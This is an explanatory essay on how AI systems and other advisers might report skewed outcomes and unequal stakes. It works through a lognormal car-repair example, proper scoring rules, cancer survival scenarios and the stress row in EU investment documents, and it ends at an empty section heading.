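# Should AI systems convey asymmetric downside risk rather than symmetric uncertainty?

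## Skewed outcomes, unequal stakes and the ways to report them

When a person asks an AI system how long a car repair will take, the system has to summarize a spread of possible outcomes. It can give a single number ("about 10 days"), a symmetric range, which extends equally far above and below the central estimate ("10 days, give or take 5"), or a skewed range, which extends further on one side ("about 10 days, but anywhere from 4 to 25"). Doctors giving a prognosis and advisers discussing an investment face the same choice. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) found no well-established norms for conveying how certain an answer is.

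The choice matters most when the possible outcomes are lopsided, or when a bad surprise hurts more than a good one helps. These two conditions are separate and need different remedies, though people often group both under "downside risk", meaning the risk of outcomes that are bad for the person advised.

### One repair in numbers

Suppose the repair time follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 days and a log standard deviation of 0.7. This means that the natural logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Because *e* to the power 0.7 is about 2, about two in three repairs take between half and twice the median, or 5 to 20 days. The upper end of that range is 10 days above the median, while the lower end is only 5 days below it.

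Curves of this kind arise when causes of variation multiply together instead of adding up. In *Analyzing lognormal data*, Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025) simulated 1,000 throws of four dice. The sums were distributed symmetrically, but the products had a long tail to the right. NASA's *Mean Time to Repair Predictions*, an engineering guide that draws on the International Space Station programme, describes the lognormal as the most common model for repair times. Most repairs are quick swaps of a part, but a few take much longer because the fault is hard to diagnose or a nut has rusted in place.

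Field data fit the model fairly well. *Modeling Maintenance Data by Exponential, Weibull, Gamma, Normal and Lognormal Distributions* (Jones, 1977) fitted five curves to a random sample of 366 repair times for a US Army utility truck. The logarithms of the times had a standard deviation of 0.77, close to the 0.7 in the car example, and the lognormal fit best. It still failed the usual statistical test at the 5% level and passed only at the 1% level, even after Jones widened the time bands to allow for rounding (mechanics had entered exactly half an hour for 148 of the 366 jobs). Motulsky and colleagues, who write for pharmacologists, call lognormal durations uncommon and suggest the gamma distribution for waiting times. The gamma also has a long right tail and can look almost identical to the lognormal, so the two differ in the exact form of the tail, but neither is symmetric. NASA also leaves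 out time spent waiting for parts, which a car owner would count, so the 10 days and the 0.7 are illustrative and not estimates for any real garage.

The table gives the example's main measures. In the formulas, *m* is the median, *s* is the log standard deviation, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the value in brackets.

| Measure | Meaning for the repair | Formula | Days |
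|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | the most likely length | *m* · exp(−*s*²) | 6.1 |
| Median | half of such repairs finish sooner | *m* | 10 |
| Mean | the average over many such repairs | *m* · exp(*s*²/2) | 12.8 |
| 10th percentile | one repair in ten is quicker | *m* · exp(−1.28*s*) | 4.1 |
| 90th percentile | one repair in ten is slower | *m* · exp(1.28*s*) | 24.5 |
| Expected shortfall | the average of the slowest tenth | mean · Φ(*s* − 1.28) / 0.1 | 36 |

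The mode marks the peak of the curve. The mean lies well to the right because a few very long repairs pull the average up, and 64% of repairs finish before it. On a normal curve the mode, median and mean coincide, so a forecaster would give the same number whichever one they chose. Here, three advisers who agree about the repair could give "best guesses" of 6, 10 and 13 days by reporting the mode, median and mean respectively. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that a request for a single-number forecast has no definite meaning until the person asking either names the measure they want or discloses the scoring rule, the formula used to grade the answer. Without such guidance, some forecasters report means, others medians or modes, and still others a deliberately off-centre figure that takes account of the consequences of error.

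A quantile, or percentile, is the value that the outcome stays below with a stated probability. Two quantiles form a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a given probability. For the repair, 4.1 to 24.5 days is an 80% prediction interval. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the range. "10 days, give or take 5" covers only 56% of these repairs, since 28% run past day 15 and 16% finish before day 5. Widening the range symmetrically to "10 days, give or take 8.3" would raise coverage to 80%, but 19% of repairs would overrun the range and fewer than 1% would finish before it. A range can therefore have the right coverage without showing whether outcomes are more likely to fall above it or below it.

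Skewness puts a number on the lopsidedness. Several definitions exist, and the easiest to read off a forecast compares the distances from the median to an upper and a lower quantile:

skewness = [(q90 − q50) − (q50 − q10)] / (q90 − q10)

For the repair this is (14.5 − 5.9) / 20.4, or 0.42. The measure runs from −1 to +1, and a symmetric distribution scores zero. O'Leary, Low-Choy and colleagues (2015), in *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments*, used it in work on experts' estimates of how many species live on coral reefs. The researchers had to allow for judgements far more lopsided than the repair curve, from experts whose best estimate was also the lowest number they thought possible.

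Tail risk, the chance and size of extremely bad outcomes, needs its own measures, and finance has two standard ones. Value at risk is the loss that outcomes exceed only with a small stated probability. If the loss is days without a car, the 90% value at risk is the 90th percentile, 24.5 days. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average loss in the cases beyond that point, here about 36 days. The difference matters in practice. If each of the slowest 10% of repairs took exactly 25 days, value at risk would hardly change, but expected shortfall would fall from about 36 days to 25.

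### What a normal curve does to the repair

The repair times have a mean of 12.8 days and an ordinary standard deviation of 10.2. A forecaster who puts those two correct figures into a normal curve gets an 80% range of 12.8 plus or minus 13.0 days, or −0.2 to 25.8. The curve implies that one repair in ten finishes before it starts. The upper end of the range is close to the true value of 24.5 days, but further out the curve's estimates are far too low. It puts the average of the slowest tenth of repairs at 31 days instead of 36, and the length that one repair in a hundred exceeds at 36 days instead of 51.

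Scientists often make this mistake too. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, collected published results in which the mean minus two standard deviations falls below zero for quantities that cannot be negative, and estimated that more than a thousand such papers appear every week. In one, researchers reported insulin levels in rats as 296 plus or minus 172, which implies a 95% range from −48 to 640. Limpert and Stahel recommend using "times or divided by" instead of "plus or minus". They restate the insulin levels as 256 times or divided by 1.71, which gives a 95% range of 87 to 753. Jones had the same problem with the Army trucks, where a normal curve gave a 14% probability of a negative repair time.

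### Days and what they cost

How much each day matters depends on the owner. One owner pays a small, fixed taxi fare for each day without the car, so a repair that finishes a day late costs as much as one that finishes a day early saves. Another has to drive to a wedding on day 14. Both face the same skewed distribution, but only the second has unequal stakes, meaning that an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other. The second owner needs to know that there is a 32% chance the car will not be ready by day 14. The median and the mean both fall before the wedding, so neither shows that risk.

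Stakes can also be unequal when outcomes aren't skewed. For example, the length of a routine job might follow a normal curve around 10 days, while its owner suffers far more from a late finish than from an early one. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, showed that when outcomes are normal and the loss from an error depends only on its size and direction, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the mean plus a correction that depends on the loss function and the variance.

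In one of their cost functions, *x* is the actual time minus the forecast, and the cost is proportional to exp(*ax*) − *ax* − 1. For positive *a*, the cost rises roughly exponentially as a job runs later than forecast and roughly linearly as it finishes earlier. The best forecast is then the mean plus *a*/2 times the variance. If *a* is 0.5, finishing four days late costs almost four times as much as finishing four days early. The best forecast for the routine job is 11 days if the standard deviation is 2 days, and 14 days if it is 4. The outcomes are symmetric in both cases, but the best forecast is still above the mean, and the gap grows with the uncertainty.

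Christoffersen and Diebold cite an older textbook remark by Granger and Newbold that a forecaster can readily accept that outcomes are symmetric, but much less readily that the costs of errors are. An AI system may have a fair estimate of the distribution of repair times from its training data, but it has no information about the wedding unless the owner mentions it. Correcting for costs therefore requires information about the person, and an adviser who corrects the forecast without saying so mixes a guess about the garage with a guess about the owner. One of the main points of disagreement is whether the adviser should make that correction at all, for instance by choosing a quantile based on the costs of errors.

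The long tail can also hold the good outcomes. *The Median Isn't the Message* (Gould, 2013) recounts how the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned in July 1982 that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a cancer that the medical literature called incurable, with a median survival of eight months after discovery. Gould writes that most people would take that figure to mean "I will probably be dead in eight months". He reasoned instead that survival times must be skewed to the right, because half of all cases have to fit between zero and eight months, while the other half can stretch out for years. The published distribution did have a tail of several years. Gould had grounds to hope for a place in it because he was young and had been diagnosed early, and he lived until 2002.

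A symmetric range of "eight months, give or take six" would have left out the hopeful part of Gould's prognosis, just as "give or take 5" leaves out the worst part of the repair. An adviser who always led with the downside would have opened with the early deaths. Skew is therefore a reason to show the long tail, whether its outcomes are good or bad, but is not by itself a reason to warn.

### Variability in the world and gaps in the model's knowledge

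The spread of a forecast comes partly from randomness in the world (aleatoric uncertainty) and partly from the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). More information can reduce the epistemic part. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the aleatoric part with a fair coin, for which no extra data would let a language model predict heads with better than 50% accuracy.

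Prabhudesai and colleagues call the two parts outcome variability and model uncertainty. They illustrate outcome variability with a drive through Manhattan from the South Ferry terminal to Columbus Circle. Even a system that knows the distance, the time of day and the approximate traffic cannot know the exact travel time, so it should answer "20–45 minutes" rather than "20 minutes", ideally stating how many trips the range covers. They do not discuss the range's skew, but the single estimate is also the minimum, as in the coral reef judgements whose best estimate was the minimum, so all 25 minutes of uncertainty lie on the late side.

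Model uncertainty appears when somebody asks a system trained in 2023 about a 2024 car. Prabhudesai and colleagues add a third source, prompt ambiguity, where the question has several readings, as when a user asks for a car's fuel economy without saying whether in the city or on the highway. All three can occur in one exchange. A user who asks for the travel time from New York to London by train may mean London, Ontario, or may have typed "train" for "plane". If the user meant "plane", the model may lack flight times and have to estimate from distance and speed. Even a model that had flight times could only give a range, because winds and airport delays vary. The repair question also combines these sources, and it is ambiguous because "how long" could mean hours of labour or days until the owner can collect the car.

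In the repair example, if the two main parts of the uncertainty are independent and both lognormal, their variances add on the log scale. Suppose that variability at the garage has a log standard deviation of 0.5 and the system's ignorance of the fault has one of 0.49. Then 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, whose square root is the 0.7 used in the example. If the owner now tells the system which part has failed, and the median stays at 10 days, the 80% interval shrinks from 4.1–24.5 days to 5.3–19.0. The late end moves in by more than five days, and the early end by little more than one. Ignorance therefore mainly lengthens the bad tail, and asking the owner a question can sometimes help more than improving the wording of a warning.

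To act on this, a system has to distinguish the sources of uncertainty. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried four ways of doing so on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The probability the model attached to its answer did not distinguish the sources, and asking for 25 guesses at once did not do so reliably. Drawing 25 separate answers with the model's randomness turned up worked better, as did examining the five most likely answers. Ambiguous questions tended to produce two peaks, a question about a fictional car produced a low, flat spread, and a question about delivery times produced a roughly normal distribution around the expected answer. The last result is somewhat suspect because delivery times, like repair times, should have a long late tail. The spread of sampled answers shows how much the model's answers vary, which may not match how actual delivery times vary.

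*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too crude for language models and proposes tracing uncertainty to specific components of the process that generates an answer. The split is still useful to the car owner because it separates uncertainty about the delay that only waiting will resolve from uncertainty that a call to the garage would reduce.

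### Three views of what the adviser should say

One view holds that the system should report the distribution with its skew intact, giving a middle estimate of 10 days, one chance in ten of less than 4, and one chance in ten of more than 25. The owner, who knows about the wedding, then decides how much the risk of a long wait matters.

Others would start with the downside and tell the owner that one repair in ten takes more than 25 days, and that those slow repairs average about five weeks. They argue that an unexpected delay usually does more harm than an early finish does good, and that an owner who has planned for the delay can easily live with an early finish.

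The remaining view is that AI systems should give a simple symmetric range, such as "10 days, give or take 5". Its proponents doubt whether readers can properly use anything more elaborate and whether language models can estimate the tails well enough to describe them.

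## The case for reporting the true shape

People who favour reporting the true shape want the adviser to give the range it believes, with one side longer only when it expects outcomes to be skewed that way. Their best argument comes from the scoring rules used to grade forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real beliefs, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, argue that strictly proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

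The Brier score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists as strictly proper, shows how this works for a yes-or-no question. The penalty is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose an adviser believes the car has a 32% chance of missing the wedding on day 14. Stating 32% gives an expected penalty of 0.218. Overstating the risk as 50% to be cautious raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and understating it as 20% raises the penalty to 0.232.

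Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. Gneiting and Raftery describe one that adds the forecaster's stated variance to the squared error of the forecast's mean. Any stated variance adds to the penalty, so an adviser graded this way would score best by giving only the mean, with no range or other sign of uncertainty.

### Why honest quantiles minimise the loss

For quantities such as days, the basic tool is the pinball loss, which grades a single stated quantile. Let *q* be the stated value, *y* the outcome, and *τ* the probability that the outcome should stay below *q*:

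pinball loss = *τ* · (*y* − *q*) if *y* ≥ *q*

pinball loss = (1 − *τ*) · (*q* − *y*) if *y* < *q*

For the 90th percentile, *τ* is 0.9. Each day the repair runs past the stated value adds 0.9 to the penalty, and each day it finishes early adds 0.1.

Now let the adviser raise *q* slightly. Write *F*(*q*) for the probability, in the adviser's own view, that the repair takes less than *q* days. In those cases the loss grows by 1 − *τ* for each day added. In the rest, it shrinks by *τ*. The expected change per added day is therefore

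(1 − *τ*) · *F*(*q*) − *τ* · (1 − *F*(*q*)) = *F*(*q*) − *τ*

This is negative while *F*(*q*) is below *τ* and positive above it, so the expected loss is lowest where *F*(*q*) equals *τ*, which is the definition of the quantile. In the repair example, 84% of repairs finish within 20 days, so raising a stated 90th percentile from 20 days cuts the expected loss by about 0.06 per day. By 30 days, 94% have finished, and each further day adds about 0.04. The expected loss is lowest at the true 90th percentile, 24.5 days.

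Gneiting and Raftery prove the result for a wider class of rules, in which any increasing function of the days can replace the days. So the honest quantile is still the best answer if the grader measures errors in log-days, or in a hire-car bill that rises every day.

### Four ranges for the same repair

A range needs two quantiles. The interval score grades them together. For a range from *a* to *b* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − *α*, it is

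interval score = (*b* − *a*) + (2/*α*) · (days by which the outcome falls outside the range)

Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, *α* is 0.2, so the score adds one point for each day of width and ten points for each day by which the repair misses the range. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that this score is 2/*α* times the sum of two pinball losses, at the levels *α*/2 and 1 − *α*/2. The adviser therefore does best by stating the true 10th and 90th percentiles. Organisers of large forecasting competitions, including M4, M5 and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, have used versions of this score.

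The table applies it to four ranges for the repair, treating each as an 80% range.

| Range in days | Width | Finish before it | Overrun it | Coverage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 24.5 (true 10th and 90th percentiles) | 20.4 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 32.8 |
| −0.2 to 20.2 (same width, centred on the median) | 20.4 | 0% | 16% | 84% | 37.2 |
| 1.7 to 18.3 (80% coverage, centred on the median) | 16.6 | under 1% | 19% | 80% | 36.7 |
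| 5 to 15 ("10 days, give or take 5") | 10.0 | 16% | 28% | 56% | 40.1 |

The symmetric range of equal width contains more outcomes than the honest range but still scores worse. It covers days on the early side, when repairs almost never finish, and starts a few hours before the repair begins, so every outcome it misses is an overrun. These overruns add 16.7 penalty points to its expected score. For the honest range, overruns add 11.3 points and early finishes add 1.0.

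The narrower symmetric range, "10 days, give or take 8.3", is harder to dismiss because it has exactly the promised coverage and is almost four days shorter. An auditor who checked only coverage and width would prefer it. It still gets a worse interval score because overruns are nearly twice as common as the one in ten an owner would expect.

Coverage did not reveal a different fault in Gneiting and Raftery's simulation of 100,000 forecasts for a series whose variability changes from step to step. Three methods of setting 95% ranges all had coverage between 94.98% and 95.08%. The method with the narrowest average ranges scored worse than the one that used the true percentiles, because its ranges shrank to a single point just when the outcome was hardest to predict.

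The interval score adds the same ten-point penalty for each day the outcome falls outside the range, whether early or late. The skewed range's better score therefore doesn't depend on assuming that delays hurt more than early finishes help. For a symmetric distribution, the same formula gives the best score to a symmetric range. If the routine job from the earlier example follows a normal curve around 10 days with a standard deviation of 2, the best 80% range is 7.4 to 12.6 days.

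### How much the choice of score matters

A sceptic could reply that the interval score favours equal tails by construction, and that a forecaster could instead report the shortest range with 80% coverage. For the garage repair, that range runs from about 2.0 to 18.5 days. It is correct, and it is nearly symmetric around the median even though the distribution is not.

There are two reasons to avoid the shortest range. First, Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, for practically relevant kinds of distribution, no scoring formula has its lowest expected value exactly when the forecaster reports that range. The same holds for a bare instruction to "give a range with 80% coverage", which infinitely many ranges satisfy, so a grader can't reliably reward honesty about either. Second, readers who know that an 80% range has equal tails can read a one-in-ten risk off each end, while readers of the shortest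 range can't tell how the remaining 20% divides.

An adviser can avoid the choice by stating the whole distribution, and the usual score for that is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. In the form where lower is better, it is

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

where *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the stated distribution and E denotes the average over such draws. The result is in days, and for a forecast that names one number it is simply the absolute error. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial scenarios, sets out its link to the other scores: the CRPS is twice the average of the pinball losses over every level from 0 to 1, whereas the interval score samples only two levels.

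That average matters in practice because each level of the pinball loss corresponds to a person with particular stakes. An owner for whom a day late is nine times as bad as a day early should plan on the 90th percentile, and an owner who minds both equally should plan on the median. Gneiting and Raftery describe a parallel result for yes-or-no forecasts, where the Brier score gives equal weight to every possible ratio between the losses from the two kinds of wrong decision. An adviser who doesn't know who is asking can serve all of these people with one honest distribution, whereas any slant that helps one of them will mislead another.

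For a typical repair and a typical owner, though, the gain from getting the skew right is modest. For the repair, the single forecast "10 days" has an expected CRPS of 6.6 days. A normal curve with the correct mean and standard deviation lowers it to about 5.1, and the true lognormal to 4.8, so most of the improvement comes from giving any reasonable spread. The CRPS weights every day on the scale equally, so it is of little use for owners who care mainly about the far tail. Gneiting and Raftery note that a grader can put more weight on the thresholds that matter.

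All these proofs also take the adviser's beliefs as given. They show that an adviser should not distort its beliefs when it reports them, but they do not help if those beliefs are wrong.

### Survival in three scenarios

Cancer doctors have tried something close to this with patients. ecancer, a cancer news site, quotes the Sydney oncologist Belinda Kiely as saying that people with advanced breast cancer want to know whether to cancel a holiday, whether they will be at a daughter's wedding, and whether to sell the house. Doctors who answer with one number, such as 12 months, are accurate only 20 to 30% of the time.

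Kiely, Martin Stockler and their colleagues start instead from the doctor's estimate of median survival for similar patients, and multiply it by 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 3. *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* (Nahm, Stockler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 12-month median. The worst case, for the 10% of patients who die soonest, is less than 3 months. The most likely case, for the middle 50%, is 6 to 24 months. The best case, for the 10% who live longest, is 36 months or more. These multiples have a skewness of 0.45, on the same measure that gave 0.42 for the repair.

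The multiples are rules of thumb from the survival curves of past trials. They rest on a finding by Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2006), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, that few patients lived for close to the time their oncologist predicted, but the predictions were not systematically too high or too low. Substantial proportions of patients lived within simple multiples of the prediction.

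The Sydney group later tested the multiples in two sets of patients. In an accuracy study, 21 oncologists estimated survival for 114 people with advanced cancer. In the trial that Nahm and colleagues report, 33 oncologists used a web tool to give the three scenarios to 222 patients, then tracked how long the patients lived.

| Actual survival compared with the estimate | Expected share | Accuracy study | Trial |
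|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of it or less (worst case) | 5–10% | 6% | 7% |
| Half to double (most likely case) | 50% | 63% | 51% |
| Three times or more (best case) | about 10% | 14% | 13% |
| Estimate within about a third of actual survival | 20–30% | 29% | 27% |

So doctors whose single-number estimates were usually far off could still describe the spread quite accurately. But the format omits some outcomes. A patient with a 12-month median hears nothing about living 3 to 6 months or 24 to 36 months, and by design about 30% of patients fall into one of those ranges.

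The multiples also fail where the survival curve has a different shape. Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma*, checked them against 15 trials of newer drugs. For targeted therapies, a quarter of the median gave an acceptable worst case in four of the five treatment groups with enough follow-up. For immunotherapies, it was too optimistic in all ten. Many patients on these drugs die early while others live for years, so the median is very long and reveals little about the early deaths. With first-line combinations of immunotherapies, one patient in ten had died by about four months, on average across the trial groups. The only such group followed for long enough had a median of 73 months, which would put the worst case at "less than 18 months". Smith-Uffen and colleagues suggest giving these patients the percentage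 alive at one, two and five years instead. An adviser that applies a standard skew to every question can be as wrong as one that always gives a symmetric range.

### When the true shape brings hope

For cancer patients, as for Gould, the long tail is mostly good news, so reporting the true shape does not mean leading with the downside. In the trial by Nahm and colleagues, 10% of the patients wanted to hear the worst case first, 20% the best case and 34% the most likely case, while 36% said the order did not matter to them.

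The Oslo psychologist Geir Kirkebøen, who like Gould had been diagnosed with incurable cancer, borrowed Gould's title for a pair of studies. In *The median isn't the message*, Kirkebøen (2019) asked 238 Norwegian oncologists and general practitioners what they would tell a newly diagnosed patient who wanted an honest answer about survival. One group of 79 doctors saw a strongly skewed survival curve with a median of three years, on which three-quarters of patients were alive after two years, 20% after five and 3% after twenty. In this group, 32 doctors dropped out at this question, and only eight of the 47 who wrote an answer mentioned that some patients live far longer than the median.

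A different group of doctors saw the same curve but chose between two prewritten answers, one giving the median and one adding the long tail. Only 12 of 79 dropped out, and 49 of the remaining 67 chose the answer with the tail, so most were willing to describe the skew when the wording was supplied.

Kirkebøen then gave the two answers to 177 healthy students, who imagined being the patient. Those who read about the long tail rated their hope at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 for those who read only about the median, a small but statistically significant difference. The groups differed more in the longest survival they thought realistic, which averaged 11.4 years in the first group and 6.5 in the second. The first figure fits much better with a curve on which one patient in five lives more than five years.

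Kirkebøen concludes that describing the skew gave readers a more realistic picture, but this is true only of the upper end. The students' average *minimum* also rose, from 2.1 to 2.8 years, although a quarter of the patients on the curve had died within two. This is probably because the longer answer gave figures for five and twenty years but none for the first two. Describing one tail appears to have shifted the whole range towards it, which suggests that an adviser who wants readers to see the true shape has to give figures for both ends.

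Kirkebøen's guidelines go further and recommend finishing with the patients who live longest, ideally with real examples, because people who picture a vivid outcome tend to neglect how improbable it is. Kirkebøen compares this to how casinos exploit the same tendency. Scoring rules don't support this step. It slants the message towards good news, which, on the argument from honest quantiles, is as hard to defend as slanting it towards bad news.

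### Whether three numbers are too many

In a survey of people with experience of cancer, most preferred hearing several scenarios to hearing one number. This is evidence against the objection that a frightened patient, or a busy car owner, wants one number and will get lost among several. The Sydney group surveyed 505 people before the trial, about half of them from oncology clinics and half from a breast cancer network. Nahm and colleagues report that 88% would want to hear all three scenarios if the prognosis were theirs, while 5% would choose only the median. The respondents also judged the two formats for a hypothetical patient. For the three scenarios, 93% agreed that the explanation would make sense, compared with 75% for the median alone, and 24% thought the three scenarios would upset people, compared with 36% for the median alone.

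People misunderstand single numbers too. In *Cancer patients' preferences for written prognostic information provided outside the clinical context*, Davey, Butow and Armstrong (2003) found that patients commonly took "median survival" to mean the average. In Kirkebøen's study, five of the 20 oncologists who passed along the median also called it the mean.

In the trial, where the numbers were about the patients' own lives, 91% of those who answered found the explanation helpful and 96% said it made sense. Oncologists judged it too complicated for the patient in only 3% of consultations, and 9% of family members found it too complicated. About 41% of patients said the explanation upset them, although 81% found it helpful to be told the worst case.

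These results suggest that three scenarios don't overwhelm people, at least when a doctor explains them in person and hands over a printed summary. They are weaker evidence for skewed ranges in general. The survey compared the scenarios with a median alone, so people might have been just as happy with "12 months, give or take 6". The trial had no comparison group and enrolled only patients who wanted figures. Of the 222 who received the scenarios, 146 returned a questionnaire.

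Above all, the survey and the trial measured attitudes. In the trial, 88% of patients said the scenarios helped them make plans, but nobody checked whether they understood the numbers, or whether they chose different treatments or planned better than they would have with a single figure. The evidence is mixed on whether survival statistics make patients' expectations more accurate. *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, a systematic review, describes a programme that offered survival statistics to people starting palliative chemotherapy. Overall, it had no significant effect on how long they expected to live. Patients with pancreatic cancer became more realistic, but those with colorectal cancer seemed to become less so. The reviewers suggest the colorectal result may be because up to 10–20% of people with the advanced disease live beyond five years, and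 patients who learn this may come to expect it for themselves.

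## The case for putting the downside first

People who want an adviser to put the downside first start from the decision that depends on the forecast. The car owner has to book a hire car, arrange a lift to the wedding or postpone a trip. The owner can easily cancel an unneeded lift but can't go back and attend a missed wedding.

Losses can be hard to reverse even when the odds are symmetric. Suppose an investment is as likely to rise by 50% as to fall by 50%. After a fall, a saver needs a 100% gain to break even, and someone who lives on the money may not be able to wait for it. "Give or take 50%" describes this investment accurately but doesn't convey that the fall matters more.

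The argument also depends on what people think to ask. An owner who asks "How long will it take?" is likely to be told about the typical repair, and one who has never heard of a five-week repair has no reason to ask how bad it could get. Horton and Grandey, who study sea-level rise, write that decision-makers often need information about unlikely but costly possibilities. Supporters of this view want the adviser to volunteer such information, because the people who most need a warning may not know to ask.

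### How many days to plan for

Suppose the owner has to plan on a single figure of *q* days. Each day by which the plan falls short costs *a*, and each day by which it overshoots costs *b*. This is the pinball loss with the owner's costs as the weights, so the same reasoning puts the best plan where the chance of finishing within *q* days is

*F*(*q*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If planning for one day too few costs four times as much as planning for one day too many, the owner should plan for the 80th percentile, which is about 18 days. If it costs nine times as much, the owner should plan for 24.5 days.

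*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) traces this result back to work from the 1970s and describes its use in fitting renewable energy into electricity grids, where the user pays for each unit of protection and loses more for each unit they go without. A hire car works the same way if it costs €10 a day booked in advance, with no refunds, and €50 a day at the last minute. Each booked day the owner doesn't need wastes €10, and each day they need but haven't booked costs an extra €40, so the ratio is 4 to 1. The table shows the average total bill for an owner who needs a car until the repair is finished.

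| Days booked in advance | What the figure represents | Average bill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | median | €334 |
| 12.8 | mean | €303 |
| 18 | 80th percentile | €283 |
| 24.5 | 90th percentile | €302 |

For the symmetric routine job, with a standard deviation of 2 days, a ratio of 4 to 1 gives 11.7 days. But when overestimates do more harm than underestimates, the same formula gives a figure below the median.

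The rule assumes that each extra day adds the same cost. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), which deals with call centres, also covers penalties that grow with the square of the error. The best forecast is then a related measure called an expectile. For the repair at 4 to 1, the expectile is 18.6 days, so the answer barely changes. The rule doesn't suit the wedding, where almost all of the cost comes at once on day 14.

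### Choosing between two garages

The economist A. D. Roy proposed a safety-first rule for such cases in 1952. An investor sets a minimum acceptable return and chooses the portfolio with the smallest chance of falling below it. If returns are normally distributed, this is the portfolio whose average return exceeds the minimum by the most standard deviations.

Suppose the car owner can choose between the erratic garage from the running example and a steady garage with the same mean of 12.8 days. The steady garage has a median of 12.2 days and a log standard deviation of 0.3.

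| Measure | Erratic garage | Steady garage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.8 days | 12.8 days |
| Median | 10.0 days | 12.2 days |
| Chance the car is not ready by day 12 | 40% | 52% |
| Chance the car is not ready by day 14 | 32% | 32% |
| Chance the car is not ready by day 21 | 14% | 4% |
| Expected shortfall (average of the slowest tenth) | 36 days | 21 days |

An adviser who compared means would call the garages equal, and one who compared medians would recommend the erratic garage. Under Roy's rule, the choice depends on the deadline: the erratic garage for day 12, either garage for day 14, and the steady garage for day 21. The shortcut for normal curves would mislead the wedding guest. For day 14, the steady garage looks better because it has 0.31 standard deviations to spare against the erratic garage's 0.12, but the two are almost equally likely to finish by then.

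Roy's rule also treats a repair that misses the deadline by a day the same as one that misses it by a month. Expected shortfall includes the length of the delay, and the steady garage is clearly better on that measure. European bank regulators use it for a similar reason. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission publishes Commission Delegated Regulation with regards to RTS* (2023), one permitted method for risks that banks cannot model is to calculate the expected shortfall of losses over the values observed in a past period of stress.

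For the hire car, the average bill depends directly on expected shortfall, which here is the mean length of the slowest fifth of repairs. An owner who books up to the 80th percentile pays €10 for each day booked, plus €50 for each day of overrun in the one case in five that runs over. The average bill is therefore €10 times the expected shortfall, which is 28.3 days at the erratic garage and 18.8 at the steady one. That makes the average bills €283 and €188, so it would be worth paying the steady garage up to about €95 more for the same repair.

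### A stress row for investors

Several public bodies already publish a bad-case figure, and European investment documents come closest to putting it first. The EU requires a short information document for packaged investment products (PRIIPs) offered to the public. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2268* (2021), which has applied since January 2023, sets out the document's table of possible returns. The top row gives the guaranteed minimum return or warns that there is none and that investors could lose some or all of their money. The stress, unfavourable, moderate and favourable scenarios follow in that order.

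For many funds, the unfavourable, moderate and favourable rows show the worst, median and best results over at least the last ten years. The stress row uses volatility from an unusually turbulent past period and shows a very poor outcome, at the 1% level for a one-year holding and the 5% level for longer ones. It may never show a better result than the unfavourable row. For products whose scenarios instead come from percentiles of an estimated distribution, the rules allow a manufacturer that fears giving investors false expectations to use lower percentiles than the standard ones, but do not similarly allow it to use higher ones.

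Flynn reports in *European Commission proposes new 'stress scenario' for PRIIPs products* that the Commission added the stress row after the European Parliament rejected an earlier draft because its projections could be over-optimistic.

Consumers did not understand the stress row well. For the European Commission's *Consumer testing services* (2020), the contractor DevStat tested an earlier version of the document on 7,684 people in five countries. The question about the stress scenario was answered correctly by 26% of participants for funds and 29% for structured products, whose returns follow a preset formula. An alternative version replaced the stress row with a guaranteed minimum and gave the chance of doing worse than each remaining scenario. With this version, the share who could tell which of two funds guaranteed their money back rose from 24% to 32%. Choices hardly changed, and roughly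 70% picked the better of two similar products with either version.

These results are discouraging for a bad-case figure without a probability, but they don't show that the row is useless, because the alternative version changed several things at once. Also, in the main test of choice, people had to find the better of two products, whereas a warning about extreme losses is meant to stop people from investing money they can't afford to lose.

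The European Supervisory Authorities' *Draft Final Report following consultation on draft regulatory technical standards* (2020) concluded that the table might not need substantial changes if its figures were appropriate. The final rules kept the stress row, added the minimum above it and left out the probabilities, so readers learn what they might get back in "extreme market circumstances" but not how rare those are. *EU-Parlament stoppt überraschend Kleinanlegerstrategie* (2026) reported that a wider reform of investor protection stalled in November 2026, when the Parliament rejected a negotiated compromise.

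### High-end snow and high-end seas

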